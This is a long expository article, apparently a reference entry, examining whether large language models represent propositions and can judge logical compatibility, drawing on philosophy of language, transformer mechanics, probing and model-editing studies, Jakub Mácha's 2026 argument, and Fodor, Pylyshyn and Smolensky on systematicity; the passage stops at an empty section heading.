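# Whether large language models can represent propositions and judge logical compatibility

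## Propositions, logical compatibility and how a language model computes

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, how to continue any text a user supplies. ChatGPT and similar assistants run on such models. People ask them to check arguments, contracts and scientific papers, and much of that work requires judging whether several claims can all be true. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether a model can make this judgement or only produce words that look like one. One claim, put forward in 2026, is that language models have only words and pieces of words to work with, not propositions. Other researchers think the models' internal states do carry propositions, and a third group thinks that what a system does with its sentences determines what they mean.

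### What a proposition is

A German speaker who says "Schnee ist weiss" and an English speaker who says "Snow is white" are saying the same thing, which on the usual view is a proposition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997), a sentence is true or false only because it expresses a proposition that is true or false. Propositions are also what people believe, doubt and know. Some sentences, such as "Shut the door", don't express propositions because they are not truth-apt, meaning they can't be true or false.

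The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* uses Galileo's belief that the earth moves, which he presumably did not hold in English, to show that a proposition keeps its truth conditions (what the world must be like for it to be true) whichever sentence someone uses to express it. If English had developed differently, the words "the earth moves" might have meant that snow is white, but the proposition that the earth moves could not have had a different truth condition.

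The same words can also express different propositions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* (2005), Smith looks out of a window in London and comes to believe that it is raining, while Ramirez, in Madrid, trusts yesterday's forecast and forms a belief expressed by the same words. Smith is right and Ramirez is wrong, so they must believe different propositions. "It is raining", said in London, is therefore compatible with "It is not raining", said in Madrid, although the two sentences look contradictory.

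The example also raises doubt about whether one thing can be both the meaning of a sentence and the object of a belief. The philosopher David Lewis suspected that the notion of a proposition was "something of a jumble of conflicting desiderata". The encyclopedia entry handles this by stipulating that propositions are the sharable objects of belief and similar attitudes, and the primary bearers of truth and falsity. This definition excludes particular utterances and passing thoughts, which two people cannot share, and concrete events, which cannot be false.

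It is much less clear what sort of thing could fit the description. The logician Gottlob Frege placed propositions in a "third realm" of abstract objects, outside space, time and any mind. Bertrand Russell, who had once believed in propositions, came to dismiss them as "curious shadowy things". If Frege was right, propositions have no location, so no brain or computer contains one. The question about language models must therefore be whether some state of the model represents a proposition, as a person's belief or a written sentence does. That question remains even if there is no third realm, because two sentences can express the same claim whether or not both are related to some abstract object.

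Philosophers have two main accounts of what propositions are, and the choice between them affects what a model would have to do to represent one. On the possible-worlds account, a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. These worlds can be understood as ways things might have been, as in Stalnaker's *Possible Worlds* (1976), which rejected the idea that they are further universes like our own.

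This account treats sentences that are true in the same possible worlds as expressing the same proposition. "Bachelors are unmarried" and "Brothers are male siblings" are both true in every possible world, so they express the same proposition, the set of all worlds. By the same reasoning, all the truths of mathematics are one proposition, and anyone who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 thereby believes that there is no greatest natural number. Many philosophers took this as a sign that the account was badly wrong. Stalnaker accepted the result because he thought it followed from a plausible view of belief as a disposition that shows itself in rational behaviour, and he thought the apparent paradoxes could be explained away.

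The rival account treats propositions as structured wholes. "Jason loves Patty" expresses a proposition made up of Jason, the loving relation and Patty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on structured propositions writes as [j[L[p]]]. "Patty loves Jason" expresses a different proposition because it arranges the same parts differently. The truths about bachelors and brothers are also different propositions, because they have different constituents. Defenders of structure disagree about what the constituents are. Russell's followers say they are the objects and properties themselves, while Frege's followers say they are ways of thinking about those objects. Frege's view would explain how an ancient astronomer could know that Hesperus is Hesperus and still be surprised to learn that Hesperus is Phosphorus, when both names stand for Venus.

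If propositions are structured, a system that represents "Jason loves Patty" has to keep track of who loves whom, and it makes sense to look inside the system for the parts and for whatever ties them together. If propositions are sets of worlds, there may be no parts to find. The system's states then have to divide up the possibilities correctly, and its behaviour might be enough to show that they do. But the worlds account has trouble describing logical mistakes. A student who accepts that 1 + 1 = 2 and rejects some difficult theorem seems to have missed a connection between two propositions, yet on this account both sentences express the same proposition, which is true in every world. The mistake would have to lie somewhere else, perhaps in the student's grasp of what the sentence says.

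### Compatibility, contradiction and entailment

Statements are logically compatible when they can all be true together. Logicians call this joint satisfiability. On the worlds account, statements are compatible if at least one world belongs to all of their sets.

Contradiction and entailment can both be defined in terms of compatibility. Two statements are incompatible when they cannot both be true. Stalnaker calls A and B contradictories if they are incompatible and if, given any set of statements that can be true together, at least one of A and B can be true along with them. The second condition ensures that at least one of A and B is true in every possible case. "The meeting is on Monday" and "The meeting is not on Monday" are contradictories. "The meeting is only on Monday" and "The meeting is only on Tuesday" are incompatible but not contradictories, because the meeting might be on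 Wednesday.

A entails B when A cannot be true while B is false, that is, when A and not-B are incompatible. Conversely, A and B are incompatible exactly when A entails not-B. A set of premises entails B when the premises and not-B cannot all be true. So a system that could reliably judge compatibility and negate any statement could also judge entailment. Statements that are already incompatible entail every statement, because no addition can make them compatible.

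Checking statements two at a time is not enough. Consider these:

- Ana is in Paris or Rome.
- Ana is not in Paris.
- Ana is not in Rome.

The first and second are compatible, since she could be in Rome. The first and third are compatible, since she could be in Paris, and the second and third are compatible, since she could be in Madrid. The three together are not. Only two facts matter here, and they allow four combinations:

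| In Paris? | In Rome? | "Paris or Rome" | "Not in Paris" | "Not in Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | true | false | false |
| yes | no | true | false | true |
| no | yes | true | true | false |
| no | no | false | true | true |

For any two of the statements there is a row that makes both true. No row makes all three true.

Larger groups can have the same problem. "Ana is in one of these twenty cities" and twenty separate denials, one for each city, cannot all be true, but any twenty of these twenty-one statements are compatible. Checking every pair, or even every group of twenty, would therefore reveal no conflict. The table also doubles in length with each further fact, which is why the general task is computationally difficult.

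Knowledge about people and cities excludes the top row of the table, with Ana in both cities at once, but logic alone does not. "The ball is wholly red" and "The ball is wholly green" conflict in a similar way. If "wooden" replaces "green", the sentences keep their form but no longer conflict, so the conflict cannot have come from their form. Such a conflict is a material incompatibility, which depends on what the ordinary words mean. Strict logical incompatibility depends only on words such as "not", "or" and "all", and remains however the other words are uniformly replaced.

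Adding the premise that nothing is both wholly red and wholly green turns the material conflict into a logical one. The difference still matters for testing language models, because a model might learn from the way people use colour words that red excludes green, and still handle "not" and "or" badly. A program that works on logical form alone would have the opposite weakness, and would treat "the ball is wholly red" and "the ball is wholly green" as compatible until someone supplied the premise.

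### Consistency, coherence and truth

A set of statements is consistent when it contains no contradiction. The word also applies to the answers that one person or model gives on different occasions. Coherence requires the statements to support each other as well. "Ana is in Rome", "Copper conducts electricity" and "The bakery shuts at five" are consistent, but they are too unrelated to be coherent. "Ana flew to Rome this morning" and "Ana has just sent a photograph from the Colosseum" are coherent because each makes the other more likely. Philosophers disagree about how to measure this support.

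Neither property guarantees truth, since Ana may have invented the flight and faked the photograph. But true statements are always consistent with one another, because whatever is actual is also possible. An inconsistent set therefore contains at least one falsehood, though we can't tell which statement is false by logic alone. Someone who has accepted all three statements about Paris and Rome has to give one up, and needs evidence about Ana to know which.

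Beliefs also come in degrees, and degrees have their own form of consistency. Suppose that a total weight of 1 is spread over all the ways things could be, and let P(A) be the weight on those in which A is true. Two constraints follow:

P(A) + P(not A) = 1

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

The probabilities of A and not-A must sum to 1, because exactly one of them is true in every possibility. Someone who gives 0.7 to "Ana is in Rome" and 0.5 to "Ana is not in Rome" violates this constraint. The probability of "A and B" also can't exceed the probability of A, because A is true in every possibility where both are true. Someone who thinks "Ana is in Rome and it is raining" is more probable than "Ana is in Rome" violates this second constraint. By the same reasoning, if A entails B, P(A) can be no greater than P(B).

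A person can obey these constraints and still be badly wrong, for example by giving a probability of 0.99 to a falsehood and 0.01 to its negation. They can also contradict themselves. Suppose that Ana is equally likely to be in Paris, in Rome or somewhere else. Each of the three statements about her then has a probability of 2/3. These probabilities obey the constraints, but anyone who asserted every statement that was more likely than not would assert all three, which contradict one another when taken together.

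### How a language model computes

A language model is a neural network, a large arrangement of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, applies a fixed function and passes on the result. Training adjusts the weights. Millière and Buckner (2026) describe the steps for the transformer, the dominant design, in *The Philosophy of Language Models*.

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding, which is the same wherever that token occurs. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. An activation is the list that the model computes for one position in the text at one layer. Researchers look for propositions in these activations.

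What makes an activation depend on context is attention. At each layer, the model computes for each position i a weighted sum of information from other positions:

new information at i = Σ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here vⱼ is a list of numbers derived from the activation at position j. The weights wᵢⱼ add up to 1 and reflect how relevant position j is to position i. In a model that predicts the next token, the sum covers only position i and the positions before it. Several such operations, called heads, run in parallel, and different heads can track different relations, such as the one between a verb and its subject. A small network then transforms the result at each position separately.

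Millière and Buckner illustrate attention with "The student chose the class because it was easy", where "it" refers to the class. Because attention is restricted to earlier positions, the activation at "it" can draw on "class" but not on "easy", the word that settles the reference. The model can therefore complete the link only when it reaches "easy", two words later. Similarly, when the three statements in the Ana example appear in order, any record of the conflict has to arise within the third statement or after it.

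After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Given "To be or not to", a language model might assign the highest probability to "be" as the next token. The program chooses a token, adds it to the text and runs the whole computation again.

These are probabilities of tokens, not the P(A) in the constraints above. A high probability for "Rome" after "Ana is in" is not a high probability that Ana is in Rome, because the total is divided among all possible next tokens, including "trouble" and "the". To get something like a degree of belief, a researcher might ask the model whether a statement is true and use the probability of "yes". But if the researcher asks about A in one run and not-A in another, the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the two probabilities add up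 to 1, so this has to be tested.

Training has two stages. In the first, the model processes text, often trillions of words, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. This produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant, typically by training it on example conversations and then on human rankings of its responses.

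Some models, called reasoning models, are also trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. A single pass through the layers allows only a fixed number of operations in sequence, but each token the model writes becomes input for the next pass, so the model can build on results it has already written. For example, a model that has written "not Paris, so it must be Rome" has less left to compute when it reaches the third statement. However, the written steps may not be the ones that determine the answer.

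Language models learn by predicting tokens, and Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to conclude that predicting tokens is all they do. That conclusion ignores post-training, and it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does. They seem right, but their point shows only that training on tokens does not rule out states that stand for propositions. It gives no reason to think that such states exist. Good answers are not conclusive evidence either, because a model can produce them from memorised text or from superficial patterns that happen to go with the right answer, so there is reason to examine the activations directly.

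### What probes and interventions can show

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations. Millière and Buckner explain the method with grammatical number. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a model should continue with "are" and not "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. To test whether the model's activations track the subject's number, researchers collect activations from many sentences, label each by whether its subject is singular or plural, and train the probe on part of the collection. If the probe does well on the rest, the activations carry information about number.

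A probe's success does not show that the model uses the information to choose the verb. The probe might have detected something else that correlates with the property in the sample, and a powerful enough probe may work out the answer itself rather than find it in the model. Failure is inconclusive too, because a simple probe will miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

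Researchers use interventions to test whether a model uses the information in its activations. They change the activations while the model is running and see whether the output changes as predicted. Millière and Buckner report an experiment in which Lasri and colleagues (2022) erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations and found that its subject–verb agreement got worse. The change has to be selective to count as evidence, because damaging a network at random also produces bad grammar.

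Even a clean intervention does not quite show that a model's internal state is a representation, because a representation can be wrong. Millière and Buckner give the example of a frog whose neural state responds to flies and occasionally to bees. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "fly or bee" and is never wrong. To say that the frog made an error, we need an account of what the state is supposed to respond to. Philosophers usually base that account on the history that selected the state, which for a language model is its training.

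With such an account, researchers can use a model's errors as evidence. Suppose a model gives a singular subject a plural verb, and the probe reads "plural" from its activations. If researchers shift the activation towards "singular", change nothing else, and the model then produces the correct verb, it had probably misrepresented the subject's number.

A test for compatibility could follow the same pattern. A probe would have to detect, from activations at the end of the third statement about Ana, that the statements conflict. It would also have to work for other subjects and wordings, since otherwise it might only be counting occurrences of "not". Researchers would then push the activation towards "no conflict". If the model now answered that all three statements could be true, while still answering correctly about each pair, that would be good evidence that it has an internal record of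 incompatibility and uses it. The evidence would be much weaker if the intervention turned every "no" into a "yes".

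## The argument that language models have no representation of propositions

In a 2025 conversation with the biologist Richard Dawkins, the psychologist Steven Pinker offered a reason why language models make things up, producing text that is always plausible but not always true. He said they generalise from similarity to their training text and blend things that tend to go together, but "there's nothing in there corresponding to a proposition", such as the proposition that Paris is the capital of France.

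Jakub Mácha's *Language Without Propositions* (2026), published in the journal Philosophies in March, develops this remark into the fullest statement of the case. Mácha, a philosopher at Masaryk University in Brno, dates the conversation to June 2025 in his text but to January 2025 in his references. June is more likely, because the two men spoke at London's Royal Institution on 3 June. The Panpsycast released that event as *Episode 144, Steven Pinker x Richard Dawkins* (2025). The video in Mácha's references has the same title as *Can We Still Be Optimistic About the Future?* (2025), an episode that Dawkins's podcast, The Poetry of Reality, released in September.

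Mácha wants to explain why language models hallucinate, or make false statements of fact. He is most interested in confident claims that appear nowhere in the training text, and he distinguishes two problems that might cause them. The truth source problem is that nobody gives a model statements reliably marked as true. Training text contains errors, users can be mistaken or dishonest, and web searches add more text of uncertain quality. The truth representation problem is that a model cannot internally represent a claim as true or false.

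Errors in the training data and the inability to represent truth are separate problems. A model trained only on truths might still recombine them into falsehoods, for example by swapping two people's birthplaces, and a model that could represent any claim as true or false might still learn errors from the internet. When Dawkins asked why a model couldn't look things up, Pinker replied that newer systems do. Mácha thinks such systems still do not address the truth representation problem, which he regards as the main cause of hallucination.

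### The argument and its rivals

The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A system that reliably avoids false statements must represent truth and falsity.
2. Truth and falsity belong to propositions, so a system that represents them must represent propositions.
3. Language models represent meaning at the level of tokens and do not represent propositions.
4. Truth therefore cannot constrain what language models produce, and they cannot reliably avoid false statements.

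The conclusion follows from the premises. It also leads Mácha to deny that models can judge logical compatibility or reach coherence, since both are relations between propositions. He compares models to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's bullshitter, who understands what truth is but doesn't care whether what he says is true. On Mácha's view, a model differs from the bullshitter because it has no concept of truth.

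Mácha claims that representing propositions is necessary to stop hallucination, not that it would be sufficient. His further thesis, that the missing representation is the *primary* cause, therefore depends on showing that other explanations fall short. He accepts a mathematical proof that every language model must go wrong on infinitely many inputs. But the proof works by constructing a special set of correct answers that no model can match, and models also go wrong on questions unrelated to that construction. Bad training text can explain why a model repeats the myth that people use ten per cent of their brains, but not why it asserts things that nobody has written. Random choice among tokens isn't the main cause either, since he thinks models often do worse on facts when the program always picks the most probable token.

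Mácha treats another possible cause of hallucination, training that rewards confident answers, as an expression of the representation problem. That seems too quick. A student who understands every proposition in an exam will still guess if wrong answers lose no marks, and a model could learn the same habit whatever it represents. So some hallucination may come from what training rewards, even in a system that meets all of Mácha's requirements.

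Those requirements are quite specific. Mácha defines a proposition by its function, as a discrete, truth-apt unit that can combine with others and that meets three conditions:

- It has a determinate value, which may be true, false or a probability of being true.
- It can be located and changed independently of other units.
- Training, design or a deliberate addition of knowledge links it to a verifiable state of affairs, or to a good substitute such as a curated database.

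These conditions apply to a model's representation of a claim rather than to the claim itself, because changing a model's weights does not change the proposition that Paris is the capital of France. Word embeddings don't meet them because a word by itself is neither true nor false. An external database of facts doesn't meet them either, because it is not part of the model.

### What happens when researchers edit one fact

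The main empirical support concerns the second condition and comes from model editing, in which researchers change a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. If the model stored each fact as a separate unit, they should be able to replace one without affecting the others. In a case Mácha reports, a model gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia. Editing it to answer "Windhoek" also made it less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia.

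He takes the example from *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021), which uses it to make the opposite point. According to the caption, the edit changes the answer to an equivalent question about Namibia and keeps the predictions for other facts the same. The probability of "Moscow" might have fallen a little without changing the answer, but that would hardly be a new hallucination.

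De Cao and colleagues had built a second network that takes in a fact and calculates how to change the first network's weights. They trained it to produce the new answer while keeping the model's probabilities for other answers close to what they were. For comparison, they tried keeping the *weights* close to what they were instead, and they also tried ordinary fine-tuning, which means further training on the new answer. These are their results for a small question-answering model, in percentages:

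| Method | New answer adopted | Other answers retained | Paraphrases answered consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all layers | 100.0 | 67.6 | 98.8 |
| Fine-tuning the first layer | 98.7 | 91.4 | 93.6 |
| Second network, weights kept close | 99.1 | 46.7 | 99.2 |
| Second network, outputs kept close | 94.7 | 98.7 | 92.1 |

Fine-tuning all the layers changed about a third of the other answers, which supports the general claim that corrections can do damage. But the best method changed little more than one in a hundred in the same model. The damage therefore depends heavily on how researchers make the change, and isn't a direct measure of how the model stores facts.

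*Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) has better examples for Mácha's purpose. It describes edits meant to change LLaMA-3's answer for the official language of the Soviet Union to Galician. After an edit by one established method, the model gave the Soviet capital as Santiago de Compostela, the capital of Galicia, and after an edit by another it gave Kiev. After an edit by a method that targets individual neurons, it still gave Moscow.

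The largest recent test supports the same conclusion. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a network of 432,562 facts from Wikipedia, linking facts that share a person, place or thing. They then fine-tuned four open models on false replacements, such as Lyon for the capital of France, and asked about facts up to five links away. More than a third of roughly 139,000 previously correct answers became wrong. Facts whose answers also appeared in many other facts were the most vulnerable, and rehearsing a small set of these during the update reduced the damage.

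The researchers also checked whether the models were just confusing similar names. Pairs with nearly identical names went wrong 63 per cent of the time, but they made up less than one per cent of all pairs. A few of the other changes may have been reasonable consequences of the false replacement, though this is unlikely for most facts several links away. The method also matters, because the models were fine-tuned on 150 questions and answers about each new "fact" with no attempt to make the smallest possible change.

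More targeted methods have a different weakness. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine of them on two models and four sets of facts. In one example, after an edit changed the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, a model completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", as intended, but it also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". Models edited with the negative statement instead also completed both prompts with "English". All nine methods failed in this way, and all did much worse when the edited model had to say whether the new fact was true or false.

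The way these methods work helps to explain the failure. They look for a change Δ to a table of weights W such that

(W + Δ)k ≈ m

where k is the activation that enters W at the end of the subject's name, here "Darrieux", and m is an activation that leads the model to the new answer. The model reads from left to right, so k is the same whether the next words are "is" or "is not". The edit therefore adds the same push towards "English" in both cases, and any difference has to come from later processing that the edit did nothing to adjust. Liu and colleagues conclude that edits probably install shortcuts between a name and an answer. That seems right, but it is a finding about edits. It doesn't tell us whether the model's original knowledge that Darrieux spoke French was a shortcut too.

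An edit that succeeds on the exact prompt used to make it can also fail on natural questions and free-form answers, or after further edits, according to the survey of earlier work in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). *KLOD* (2026) cites evidence that as edits accumulate, models may lose the earlier ones and get worse at reasoning.

Some of this damage is avoidable. The method in *AlphaEdit* (2024) restricts the change Δ so that Δk is close to zero for activations linked to other knowledge, and the outputs for those activations therefore barely change. In an example from *MetaKE* (2026), an edit with an older method was meant to make the model describe Tapio Kantanen as a citizen of Bulgaria, but the edited model wrote that his passport was "French French French", repeating the word dozens of times. After an edit with AlphaEdit, the model wrote fluently about his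 Bulgarian passport. This is only one case, but it suggests again that part of the damage comes from clumsy editing.

### Must beliefs be independent?

A perfect editing method should also change the facts that depend on the edited one. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) point out that if we add the fact "Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp", for example, then Johnny Depp must also be Jack's father, and his other children must be Jack's siblings. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) therefore sets two goals. If an athlete changes teams, facts that depend on the team should change too, while the athlete's nationality should stay the same.

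When people change one belief, they also change related ones, or ought to. Someone who learns that Ana has moved from Paris to Rome should also revise what they think about her commute and the language she hears in the street. Leaving those beliefs unchanged would be a failure of reasoning. And no one can reach into a person's brain and alter only the belief that Windhoek is the capital of Namibia. If representing propositions required that sort of access, people would not represent them either.

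Mácha requires independence only between propositions that are independent in reality, which is close to what the editing researchers want. On this reading the Soviet example supports him, because a country's official language doesn't determine which city is its capital. But the example shows only that the model's records of these facts are poorly separated, not that it has no such records. People who mix up the capitals of Slovenia and Slovakia still have beliefs about both countries, though some of those beliefs are wrong.

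The strict definition also weakens the argument as a whole, because "proposition" has to mean the same thing in premises 2 and 3. Premise 2 is plausible if a proposition is just whatever can be true or false, but that definition doesn't require separate, modifiable units. If beliefs are dispositions, as Stalnaker held, no part of the believer may correspond to any single belief. The evidence for premise 3, which comes from editing, is about exactly such units. It therefore supports premise 3 only on the strict definition, and on that definition premise 2 needs an argument that Mácha doesn't supply. He cites Frege and Stalnaker, among others, as defining propositions by the roles they play, but the roles he lists are being believed, being true or false, and being what sentences mean.

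### Does avoiding falsehood require representing truth?

Premise 1 is less secure than it looks. A pocket calculator gives correct sums even though nothing inside it stands for truth. It has states that stand for numbers, and these control the display. Similarly, a language model might avoid some falsehoods because its states vary with the facts, even if none of those states marks a statement as true.

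A defender could reply that a calculator deals with one narrow subject, and that its designers guaranteed the results in advance. A model that answers questions about anything has no such guarantee, so it would need some way to compare a possible answer with what it has learned and reject the answer if they conflict. That is close to representing the answer as false. This reply is fair, and it probably saves a version of premise 1 for systems that must be reliable on every subject. But truth could still influence a system that lacks such a check, so step 4 should be limited to the claim that the influence is unreliable.

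Judging whether statements are compatible requires knowing what they mean, but not whether they are true. Mácha gives the example of inferring that the path will be wet from "If it rains, the path will be wet" and "It is raining", and he says that a model must be able to ascertain whether it is raining. But a person looking at a clear sky can work out what would follow if it were raining. Similarly, nobody needs to know where Ana is, or even whether she exists, to see that she can't be in Paris or Rome while being in neither. The first and third of Mácha's conditions, a determinate value and a link to a verifiable state of affairs, are therefore unnecessary for this task, and a model could judge compatibility even if the truth source problem remained unsolved.

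### Tokens, layers and weights

Premise 3 is that models represent meaning only at the level of tokens. That fits the embeddings fairly well, but not the later activations, which depend on context. Mácha knows this, and he also concedes that atomic propositions, by which he means basic claims whose truth doesn't depend on one another, "are indeed represented in the basic layer", each spread over a vast number of vectors (lists of numbers). This concession is hard to reconcile with the premise. If it is right, the model does have something corresponding to a proposition, and the complaint is about its format.

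Being spread out doesn't by itself make a representation hard to change separately. Take an activation with only two numbers in it, and suppose that one claim corresponds to the direction (1, 1) and another to the direction (1, −1). Both claims use both numbers. But the two directions are at right angles, since

1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

and a change along one leaves the reading along the other exactly as it was. What would cause interference is overlap between the directions, and Mácha would have to show that separately. The editing results are some evidence of overlap, though they vary too much with the method to tell us how much of it there is.

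The paper is also wrong about where the problem comes from. It contrasts a basic layer of token vectors with a middle layer that it says post-training creates through optimisation and model editing. But next-token training already shapes every layer, and post-training only adjusts the result. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, which Mácha cites, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) traced factual recall to middle layers in GPT models that had undergone no post-training. De Cao and colleagues likewise say that models acquire factual knowledge in the first stage of training and can recall it without fine-tuning. Model editing is mostly a research technique. Post-training therefore doesn't create the middle layers, and problems with editing them don't show that facts were put in the wrong place.

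Mácha uses "basic layer" for token vectors in some places and for the model's weights in others, which tends to obscure the difference between weights and activations. Weights stay the same from one text to the next and hold whatever the model has learned about Namibia, while activations are computed afresh for each text. Almost all the evidence about editing concerns weights. But a model judging three new statements about Ana has no stored fact about her to edit. It needs to represent the content of the statements in its activations until it has answered. A model might do this well even if it stores its general knowledge in an entangled form, or do it badly even if that knowledge is neatly separated.

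### Atomic propositions as vectors

Mácha's own remedy is to give each atomic proposition a separate vector at right angles to all the others. He presents this as a research programme and does not claim to know that it can be done. The idea comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1922). In that book, atomic propositions are independent, so none can be inferred from another, and all other propositions are built from them with words such as "not" and "or".

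In vector terms, the state of the system would be a sum

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

where each vᵢ stands for an atomic proposition and the number aᵢ records whether it is true. If the vectors are at right angles, an engineer can change a₁ from "false" to "true" without affecting any other value. This would meet the second condition exactly. Mácha sees partial steps towards it in sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into large numbers of simpler features, and in large concept models, which work with one vector for each sentence-like idea.

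One difficulty is space. A list of d numbers has room for at most d directions that are all at right angles to each other, and activations in large models usually contain thousands of numbers. Zhang and colleagues' network of Wikipedia facts already contains more than 400,000 facts. Mácha admits that he would need far more vectors than the 50,000 or so that models now use for tokens, but this comparison understates the problem because token vectors don't have to be at right angles. Allowing directions that are only nearly at right angles makes room for many more, but it also brings back a little interference between each pair, which can add up.

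Wittgenstein himself found a deeper difficulty. "The ball is wholly red" and "The ball is wholly green" look like atomic propositions, but they cannot both be true of the same ball, so they are not independent, as atomic propositions must be. In 1929 he thought that this might only mean that nobody had yet found the right analysis of such statements. Soon afterwards he gave up the search and called the idea of atomic propositions a mistake. The paper's own example of a simple fact has the same problem. If Windhoek is Namibia's only capital, then no other city is, so an engineer who set "Windhoek is the only capital" to true would also have to set the same claim about every other city to false.

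Mácha replies that independence is an ideal for engineers to aim at. They could treat certain claims as basic for practical purposes, accept some dependence between them, and leave a higher level of the system to manage the logical ties. This is reasonable as engineering, but it moves the problem of compatibility to the higher level. If "red" and "green" have independent vectors, the system can set both to true at once, and nothing in the vectors records the conflict. The higher level would have to detect it, and Mácha doesn't say how.

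## Arguments from structure, negation and speaker's intention

Mácha's case depends heavily on what happens when researchers edit a model. Other writers reach the same or a similar conclusion by considering the structure of thought, the logic of "not" and the role of intention in speech. Their arguments don't rely on the evidence from editing, so they could succeed even if Mácha's fails.

### Systematic thought

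Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called this feature of thought systematicity. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), they used it to argue against connectionism, the theory that the mind is a network of simple units. A language model is a network of the same general kind.

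Fodor and Pylyshyn compared two ways of knowing a language. Someone who memorises a phrase book might learn how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because each phrase is a separate item. Native speakers don't have such gaps, because they build both sentences from the same words and rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that thoughts must also be built from parts that keep their meaning when they change places.

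The networks they had in mind lack such parts, though the labels researchers give to units can hide this. Suppose a network represents "John loves Mary" with the features "John-as-lover", "loves" and "Mary-as-loved". In the network, "John-as-lover" is unrelated to "John-as-loved", even though both labels contain "John", and the network could have one feature without the other.

Inference raises the same problem, and it matters more for judging compatibility. People who can infer P from "P and Q and R" can also infer it from "P and Q". Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that an unstructured network might make only one of these inferences, or handle statements with three or five parts but not two or four. Such a network might detect that "Ana is in Paris or Rome" conflicts with "Ana is not in Paris" and "Ana is not in Rome" taken together, but fail to detect the same kind of conflict with three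 cities.

They accepted that a network can run a system of symbols, as the circuits of an ordinary computer do. But if a network has no structured symbols, it does not explain why thought is systematic. If it has them, it is only the machinery that runs a symbol system, and connectionism is no longer a rival to the symbolic theory of mind.

Only half of this dilemma threatens the idea that language models represent propositions. A model that implemented a system of structured symbols would represent structured propositions. The other half, on which a model has no such system, supports a weaker claim than Pinker's remark that nothing in a model corresponds to a proposition. Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed that networks represent things, and they noted that a representation of "P and Q" need not itself have parts. An unstructured network could therefore have a state that represents John's loving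 Mary without having one that represents Mary's loving John.

### Binding by multiplication

Such a network needs binding, which means recording which thing has which property or fills which role, as well as which concepts are present. Adding a vector for John to a vector for Mary doesn't record who loves whom, because the sum is the same either way. In *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* (1988), the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed multiplying each thing's vector by a vector for its role, then adding the results.

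Let John be (1, 2) and Mary (3, 1), and let the role of lover be (1, 1) and the role of loved one (1, −1). To bind a person to a role, the network multiplies each number for the person by each number for the role. This operation is called the tensor product, written ⊗:

John ⊗ lover = (1, 1, 2, 2)

Mary ⊗ loved = (3, −3, 1, −1)

The sum of these represents "John loves Mary". Swapping the two people gives a different sum:

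John loves Mary = (4, −2, 3, 1)

Mary loves John = (4, 2, 3, −1)

The network can also recover who does what. To find the lover in "John loves Mary", it multiplies each pair of numbers by the role (1, 1), adds the results and divides by 2:

(4 × 1 + (−2) × 1) / 2 = 1

(3 × 1 + 1 × 1) / 2 = 2

The answer, (1, 2), is John. The same procedure with (1, −1) gives (3, 1), which is Mary.

The calculation is this simple because the two roles are at right angles. Smolensky notes that if they aren't, recovery is less direct but still exact, provided that no role is a weighted sum of the others. With two numbers per role, only two roles can meet this condition, so a network that also bound the verb to a role would need longer lists. As a network approaches its capacity, the things it has bound gradually become harder to tell apart.

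The representations of the two thoughts are therefore made from the same parts, although no single number belongs to John or to Mary. This answers Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 complaint that nobody had seriously proposed a way to put such structure into a network. It doesn't settle the whole dispute, because they also wanted to know what ensures that minds are always systematic, and a network that can be systematic doesn't explain that. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) still described it as unclear whether models of this sort met the challenge.

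Training may partly explain why a language model would be systematic. A model with a separate state for every ordered pair of a thousand people would need 999,000 states, whereas binding needs a thousand vectors for the people and two for the roles. Binding would also let the model handle pairs that were absent from its training data, an ability that training on varied text rewards. This makes systematicity likely but doesn't guarantee it, which fits the evidence that Millière and Buckner review. Standard transformers were almost perfect at using known words in new combinations within familiar structures. They did very badly when they had to produce new structures, such as more deeply nested phrases, though later work attributed some of these failures to quirks of the tests. Measurements are needed to establish whether trained language models bind in anything like Smolensky's way.

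Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025) make a recent version of the structural argument in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*. They tested o3-mini-high, an older OpenAI reasoning model. It failed to reject "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have", which makes no sensible comparison, and "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John", which is missing a verb. But people often accept both kinds of sentence at first, and nobody concludes from this that people don't represent sentence structure, so such mistakes are weak evidence about what a system represents.

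### A proof about "not"

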